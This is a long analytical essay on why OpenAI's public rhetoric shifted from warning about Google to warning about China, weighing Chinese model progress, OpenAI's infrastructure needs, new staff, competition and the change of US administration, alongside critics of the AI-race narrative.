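Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks, and Google was attracting users with its image generator, Nano Banana, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Altman, who had already warned his staff about Google's comeback, sent the code-red memo on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

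Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, a person familiar with the memo told Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better at generating images and better adapted to each user. Besides advertising, OpenAI postponed AI agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse, PPC Land reported. Altman wrote that these projects were delayed, not cancelled, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

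LLMrefs' *OpenAI declares "code red" as Google catches up in AI race*, a software vendor's blog post, adds that ChatGPT had already been under a "code orange", the middle of three levels of urgency. It also says that Altman announced daily calls for the people in charge of improving ChatGPT. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier because ChatGPT threatened its search business, according to Fortune (2025).

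The passages that journalists have quoted from the December memo don't mention China. Nobody has published the whole text, so Altman may have mentioned China in the rest of it. But if he had thought that Google was about to build AGI and would misuse it, he would more likely have moved people into research than to work on faster replies and better images.

A reasonable objection is that OpenAI funds its research partly with revenue from ChatGPT, so losing customers to Google could eventually make it lose the race to AGI as well. The memo is consistent with this argument, but the argument does not appear in any of the quoted passages.

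### Where Anthropic stands

Anthropic has risen among OpenAI's rivals, though it is hard to say exactly how far. OpenAI listed Claude as a competitor in its plan for early 2025, and by the end of that year Claude was popular with business customers, according to MacRumors. OpenAI's current view of its competitors would normally appear in its stock-market prospectus, but OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, and Huxiu reports that it has postponed its listing until 2027.

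In policy debates, Altman now argues most with Anthropic, while Google has often been on his side. According to Axios, Google joined OpenAI in July 2026 in signing the letter supporting open models, which Anthropic did not sign. That month Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders had once feared as a possible AGI dictator, proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI's proposal that September also gave a federal agency a leading role in standards.

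Altman has sided with Anthropic on some issues. He backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the day Amodei published it, and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, he said the government's treatment of the company set "an extremely scary precedent" (Semafor, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*, 2026).

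### From control of AGI to market share

OpenAI named its rivals on different grounds in 2025, depending on whom it was addressing:

| Date | Setting | Rival | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Filing to the White House | China | It would spread authoritarian AI |
| 22 April | Testimony in the search case | Google | It withholds search data and dominates distribution |
| 24 September | Meeting with EU competition officials | Google, and reportedly Microsoft and Apple | They lock in customers and hold important data |
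| 27 October | Letter to the White House | China | It builds power stations faster |
| 1 December | Altman's memo to staff | Google and other AI companies | They are catching up with ChatGPT |

In 2015 and 2016, OpenAI's founders worried about what Google would do with AGI. None of the complaints about Google in the table is about that. A court could settle most of them by making Google share data or limiting the deals it can sign, but a data-sharing order would not have reassured Musk about Google's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

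However, antitrust officials deal with markets, so OpenAI had no reason to raise the prospect of an AGI dictator with them, even if its leaders still worried about it. Altman's remarks when he could choose his own subject are better evidence of whether that earlier fear remains.

Altman returned repeatedly in 2026 to the worry that control of AI could become concentrated. In April, Anthropic said it would not release its Claude Mythos model to the public because of the dangers. According to Index.vn, Altman responded that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group", and that "fear-based marketing" helped them justify it. He raised the same worry in an August interview with David Senra. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, and TechRadar both took this as a reference to Amodei. In September, Revell (2026) reported in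 *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman named concentrated power and loss of control over AI as the two dangers that could derail progress.

Altman made his fullest statement in the October interview with Politico, where he called control by one laboratory "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Huxiu's summary attributes the wish for such control to Anthropic. But in Stanciuc's report and Huxiu's own version of his answer, Altman attributes it only to some people or to a school of thought in San Francisco. He was discussing his differences with Anthropic, so the implication was clear enough, but he did not directly accuse the company of wanting sole control.

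Anthropic would probably reject the description. Its spokesperson told Politico that its proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models. Altman also accepts testing and limits for those models, and according to Huxiu his most direct objection was to licensing models that are a generation or two behind. On this point the two companies may disagree mainly about which models the rules should cover. The more plausible version of Altman's worry is that strict rules could still reduce the number of companies able to build the best models.

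In 2015, OpenAI's founders feared an owner who wanted power or would find it hard to give up. Altman now worries that people who sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe will concentrate power in the process. He told Politico, in Huxiu's paraphrase, that overly harsh restrictions could leave AI to a few companies, a few oligarchs or even a single superpower. He did not exempt the United States, so this objection is broader than the choice he posed in 2024 between democratic and authoritarian AI. It resembles his 2015 objection to any single owner, including the American government.

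Altman's solution is to give the public access to powerful models, and he said in April that OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases". This suits a company that sells chatbots to the public, but it does not remove the concentration of power that the founders feared. In 2016 Brockman hoped that many people with roughly equal AI would keep any bad actor in check. OpenAI lets customers use its best models but does not release the weights. It decides what the models will do, sets their prices, and can cut off anyone's access.

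## Explanations for the change in rhetoric

By 2025, OpenAI's complaints about Google were about business competition, and China was the only rival it warned might misuse powerful AI. At least five things could have caused this change, and they would have produced it at different times.

| Explanation | When the change should begin | What OpenAI's language should follow afterwards |
|---|---|---|
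| Chinese AI improved | When Chinese models came close to American ones | The gap between the two countries' models |
| OpenAI needed the government | When it needed power, permits or money that it could not get alone | Its requests to officials |
| OpenAI hired new people | When they arrived | Who wrote each document |
| Google was no longer a useful rival to name | When OpenAI took the lead, in late 2022 or 2023 | OpenAI's position relative to Google |
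| Washington changed | When a new administration took office or seemed likely to | The administration's own vocabulary |

More than one of these explanations may be true, because the change came in stages. Altman's op-ed appeared in July 2024. By January 2025 OpenAI was naming the Chinese Communist Party, and that March Lehane called copyright a matter of national security. By October his language about China was milder again.

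### How close were the Chinese models?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, six months after Altman's op-ed. The release can explain why OpenAI's language became harsher that spring, but not why Altman began using democratic-versus-authoritarian rhetoric.

Slower progress before R1 might explain that. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index, compared the best American and Chinese models on tests of general knowledge, questions with images, mathematics and programming. The American lead in programming fell from 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 3.7 a year later, and the lead in general knowledge fell from 17.5 points to 0.3.

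Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, recorded the same trend. Its ratings work much like chess ratings, so a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. The American lead was 103 points in January 2024, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, and 23 points in February 2025, according to The Decoder. The best American model's expected share of wins against the best Chinese model therefore fell from 64% to 53%. If the lead shrank at a steady rate, it was about 60 points when the op-ed appeared, which gives an expected share of 59%.

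Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. R1 was 130 days behind, which leads back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. R1 had therefore caught up with a model that OpenAI had not yet released when Altman published the op-ed.

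The Next Web (2026) reported that an Anthropic model led one from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, by 39 points on the Arena in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives the lead as 2.7%, apparently by dividing the points by the rating. The percentage means little because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary, but a 39-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 56% against the ByteDance model.

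| Date | Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Four benchmarks | 13.5 to 31.6 percentage points | Stanford HAI |
| January 2024 | Chatbot Arena | 103 points | Voronoi |
| July 2024 | Chatbot Arena | About 60 points, if the lead shrank steadily | Estimate from the January 2024 and February 2025 figures |
| End of 2024 | The same four benchmarks | 0.3 to 8.1 percentage points | Stanford HAI |
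| January 2025 | Lag of R1 at release | 130 days | Raschka |
| February 2025 | Chatbot Arena | 23 points | The Decoder |
| March 2026 | Chatbot Arena | 39 points | The Next Web |
| 4 November 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |

Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Because most leading Chinese models are open, public scores may make them look closer to American models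 than they are.

The Chinese challenge was already growing when Altman wrote the op-ed, so this explanation fits when the rhetoric began, even without R1. However, as evidence of China's progress, he cited a government target from 2017. If recent Chinese models had alarmed him, he would probably have mentioned one.

OpenAI's later language also did not track how far Chinese models lagged. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was half as far behind as DeepSeek's R1 had been. Yet OpenAI's language had softened. It called DeepSeek state-controlled in March 2025, but by October 2026 Altman was rejecting zero-sum thinking about China. R1 may have caused more alarm because it was a surprise, which a chart of scores cannot show.

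### Altman's own reasons

At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, Altman talked at some length about China. "I'm worried about China," he said (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). He thought the United States was underestimating how fast and how broadly China was advancing. NDTV quoted him as saying that China could probably build inference capacity, the computing power for running models, faster than the United States. He saw research and products as separate matters, so he did not expect a simple answer to which country was ahead.

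Altman's instinct was that export controls did not work. In remarks quoted in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*, he said a government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or "find workarounds".

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman said that without them the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". According to Windows Central, he added that this was not the only factor in the decision, "but that loomed large".

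The release is better evidence of concern than the remarks, because OpenAI gave away models that some customers might have paid for. But a company losing developers to a cheap foreign supplier would do the same whether or not it cared about authoritarian government. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026) lists DeepSeek's main model at $0.28 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and OpenAI's at $1.75. The August remarks that journalists quoted were about capacity, chips and whose models people would build on, and did not mention surveillance or the Communist Party.

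Five months after Lehane asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, however, Altman departed from that lobbying position by telling reporters that he doubted such controls would work. At the same dinner he agreed that investors were too excited about AI, an unusual admission from the head of an AI company that was raising money. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said about China.

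### Power, permits and contracts

OpenAI's need for government help was already clear in May 2024, when Altman spoke at Brookings. He said he felt "reasonably good" about the supply of chips, but that finding the energy to run them and building the data centres both seemed "super hard right now". He hoped private investors would pay for most of this infrastructure. Even if the government paid nothing, he said, it would have to help with permits and supply chains.

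Eleven weeks later, Altman published the op-ed, which included data centres and power plants among its four proposals. The need for infrastructure fits the timing of the change in rhetoric better than R1's release does, and that need kept growing. In October 2024, Lehane estimated that the country would need 50 gigawatts for AI by 2030, more than any one company could provide (Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*). He wanted economic zones where energy projects could move quickly, and a national policy on transmission lines modelled on Eisenhower's highways.

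On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked that American AI not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*. The day before, he had visited the huge Stargate data centre that partners were building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

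Lehane later described the bargain openly to Axios (*Reimagining government + business + AI*, 2026). He said that AI companies need light regulation and contracts, while the government needs AI systems. He added that the two had become so dependent on each other that they might need a new public-private hybrid to manage them.

This explanation also accounts for the reported briefings of 2017, when Altman wanted billions of dollars from intelligence officials, and for 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency without basing his case on China. Competition with China is a poor argument for rules that would bind only American companies.

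OpenAI's needs can explain why China appears in its requests to officials, but they explain the changes in tone less well. Lehane's letter of October 2025 asked for at least as much electricity and public support as his March filing, yet its language about China was much milder. Something else has to explain why Altman and Lehane sometimes described a struggle between political systems and sometimes a competition to build.

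### When Lehane arrived

Lehane worked in Bill Clinton's White House, ran policy and communications for Airbnb, and then moved into cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of his career, says he officially joined OpenAI in August 2024 after informally advising the company and Altman. He started as vice president of global policy and sat on the executive team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy*. By March 2025 he was chief global affairs officer and had met administration officials many times about AI policy.

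Lehane held no post at OpenAI when the op-ed appeared on 25 July 2024, but he may still have contributed to it. He told Albergotti that he had offered Altman advice after ChatGPT's sudden success, and that this "eventually led to the conversations about coming in".

Lehane and Altman used some of the same phrases. In his October interview, Lehane twice said "small 'd' democratic", as Altman had when previewing the op-ed, and he also mentioned "commercial diplomacy", one of the op-ed's four headings. Lehane may have given Altman these phrases or picked them up from him when he joined OpenAI, but nobody has published a draft that would show which.

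Lehane's influence on what came later is much clearer. He told Albergotti that everything came down to "whether democratic AI is going to prevail over autocratic AI". His model was the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which built the world's financial system on the US dollar and, in his view, helped to spread democratic values. OpenAI's paper for Europe made a similar comparison to "financial rails" the next year. He divided other countries into circles of allies, with "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere that would have to choose between the United States and China. The March 2025 filing divides countries in much the same way, into three tiers.

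Lehane was willing to describe a contest between political systems, but not one between American companies. When Albergotti asked about Elon Musk, who was also competing with OpenAI, Lehane answered that a team should concentrate on its own game.

New staff are also a poor explanation on their own, because Altman chose them. If he had already decided that OpenAI's future depended on Washington, he would have wanted someone who knew how to run a campaign there. The company also recruited Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, to lead its national security policy. These appointments may have resulted from the change, which the new staff then helped to carry out.

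### When the argument about Google stopped working

OpenAI's founders had argued that a rich company ahead of everyone else should not own AGI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people could describe OpenAI as that kind of company. It had also taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, so Altman would have found it awkward to give a speech in Washington about the dangers of giant technology companies.

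After the 2024 election, Sam Altman had to deal with an incoming vice president, JD Vance, who suspected that companies such as OpenAI and Meta wanted regulation because it would keep out newcomers. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "the little up-and-comer very recently". Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*, pointed out that this was a modest description of a company backed by billions of dollars from Microsoft.

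The dates fit half of this explanation. By 2023, OpenAI had stopped mentioning Google in its public case for building AGI, as one would expect of a company that had just taken the lead. But it did not replace Google with China that year. Its superintelligence plan of May 2023 named no rival, and a few weeks later Altman invited Chinese scientists to cooperate. The loss of Google as a rival therefore cannot by itself explain why OpenAI chose China a year later.

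Events in 2026 support this explanation better. By March, OpenAI's best model ranked fourth among those of American companies on the Arena, with 1,481 points, behind models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495) and Google (1,494), according to Stanford HAI. In the following months, Altman again warned about a few people controlling AI, and journalists took him to mean Anthropic. In both 2015 and 2026, he worried about concentrated power when an American competitor was ahead. But he also had other disagreements with Anthropic, and two cases are limited evidence.

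### From Biden to Trump

President Biden's 2023 executive order was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It mentions civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination, according to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. The title of Trump's Action Plan included "Winning the Race", and the plan called victory by the United States and its allies "imperative", as *Against racing to AGI* notes.

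OpenAI's language changed with the administration's. Its October 2024 statement on Biden's security memorandum emphasised human rights and oversight, and by January 2025 the company was writing about freedom. On 6 November 2024, just after Trump's victory, Altman posted that it was "critically important" for the US to keep its lead in "developing AI with democratic values". A few weeks later he told Fox Business that he believed Trump would be "very good" at building infrastructure.

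Lehane was fairly open about the adjustment. In March 2025 he told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going" (*Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, 2025). He spoke of a "vibe shift" and said that the biggest risk might now be missing out on the opportunity. Axios contrasted this with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. Lehane attributed the shift to people learning more about the technology. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why OpenAI's list of democratic values changed within three months.

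A change of president cannot explain the op-ed, which appeared while Biden was in office and the election was close. Competition with China also predated Trump's return. Biden had restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and the interviewer at Brookings treated the AI race as an established fact in May 2024. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Trump's victory is a good explanation for why OpenAI dropped oversight from its rhetoric and added "freedom", but not for why it chose China as the rival.

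### Is the race a fiction?

Some critics think the people who warn about the race are helping to create it. In his essay in The Wire China about Beijing's long-term priorities, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of advanced AI, called the story of a US–China race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". The essay is illustrated with an excerpt from one of OpenAI's letters to the White House science office.

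He had worked on the subject since 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the spread of race rhetoric but accepted that it reflected real changes, including the competition for researchers and China's ambitious national goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his later, harsher conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

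*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the fullest statement of the case, a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that many of the people who promote this one gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. OpenAI was one of many promoting the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, found technology companies making the argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

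The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the commission's call for an American AGI project on the day it came out in November 2024. One commissioner had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report and found no evidence for this claim. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that America should build it. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens. Lovely also noticed that Lehane had warned of a "compute gap" the week before. A year later, Lehane wrote about an "electron gap".

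Lovely acknowledged that he had not shown that China was not racing. A secret programme would leave few traces in a public report, and his evidence about Beijing's aims came largely from official statements, which governments write to influence their audience. But a commission that asks for a Manhattan Project should be able to give its reasons.

The critics' greatest worry is that the story could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it is not racing now. A simple model with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose a government values the outcomes like this:

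- 3 if neither country races;
- 2 if it races alone;
- 1 if both race;
- 0 if only the other country races.

If a government thinks the other country will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Racing is better when *p* is above one half. Speeches and filings that move a government's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

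The result depends on how much winning is worth. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is always better, whatever the government expects the other side to do, and the rhetoric makes no difference. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes something like this, because he thought a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive. The critics' warning is therefore strongest if a lead would be useful but not decisive.

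### A profitable warning can be true

The best answer to the critics is that a threat may be real even if the people warning about it profit from the warning. Their financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and some exists. Independent measurements put Chinese models months rather than years behind American ones, and Chinese law gives the government power over the companies that make them.

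People who work on the subject at OpenAI and Anthropic give similar estimates of the American lead over China in AI. In mid-2026, Baker of OpenAI put it at around six months in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic, said six to nine months, and thought it would be nearer 18 if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models. He also pointed out that China's Politburo, the Party's top leadership, had held a session on AI, and that Xi Jinping had been clear about its strategic importance.

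Both held senior posts in the Biden administration and now work for companies that gain from the warning. But Baker said that China's researchers would probably have "very capable models" even without distillation. That weakens OpenAI's complaint about copying, so she had little reason to say it unless she believed it.

This answer does not depend on China racing to AGI. A government that wants AI for factories and policing could still do great harm with a powerful model that one of its companies built for commercial reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about Beijing's priorities therefore counts against the claim that there is a race, but it gives little reason to dismiss Altman's fear of authoritarian AI.

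It is also a defence of what OpenAI said rather than an explanation of the timing. The Communist Party already governed China in 2015, when Altman was worried about Google, and in 2023, when he was asking Chinese scientists for help. Only something that changed in the meantime can explain the new rhetoric, which points back to the narrowing gap and OpenAI's own circumstances.

### What would separate the explanations

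Drafts of the op-ed and Altman's messages from the spring and summer of 2024 would be the most useful documents. If they showed that Lehane or another adviser proposed the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI to win support for data centres, OpenAI's needs and its new people would explain most of the change. If the drafts followed an internal briefing on how fast Chinese models were improving, the Chinese challenge would become the leading explanation. Musk's lawsuit made the founders' emails public, so another lawsuit might do the same for these documents.

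OpenAI's stock-market prospectus, once public, will also help show whether the company's concern about China goes beyond lobbying. American law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks and lets those investors sue, so the prospectus will have to describe threats to the business. A much longer discussion of China than of Google would suggest that the concern does go beyond lobbying, although investors care more about lost sales than about who controls AGI.

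Future events could also help distinguish between the explanations. If Chinese models fell well over a year behind while OpenAI still needed power lines and permits, OpenAI's language should become milder if the Chinese challenge explains the rhetoric, but stay the same if OpenAI's needs explain it. If a president with different priorities took office or Lehane left OpenAI, any change in the company's vocabulary would help show how much of it came from the White House or from Lehane. If Google took a commanding lead and Altman again warned about Google owning AGI, that would support the idea that OpenAI names whichever rival suits its position.

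The hardest test of OpenAI's rhetoric would be whether it supported a policy that weakened China's position but clearly hurt OpenAI too, such as limits on selling AI to Gulf governments with close Chinese ties. The release of gpt-oss was only a partial test, because it also helped OpenAI compete for developers.
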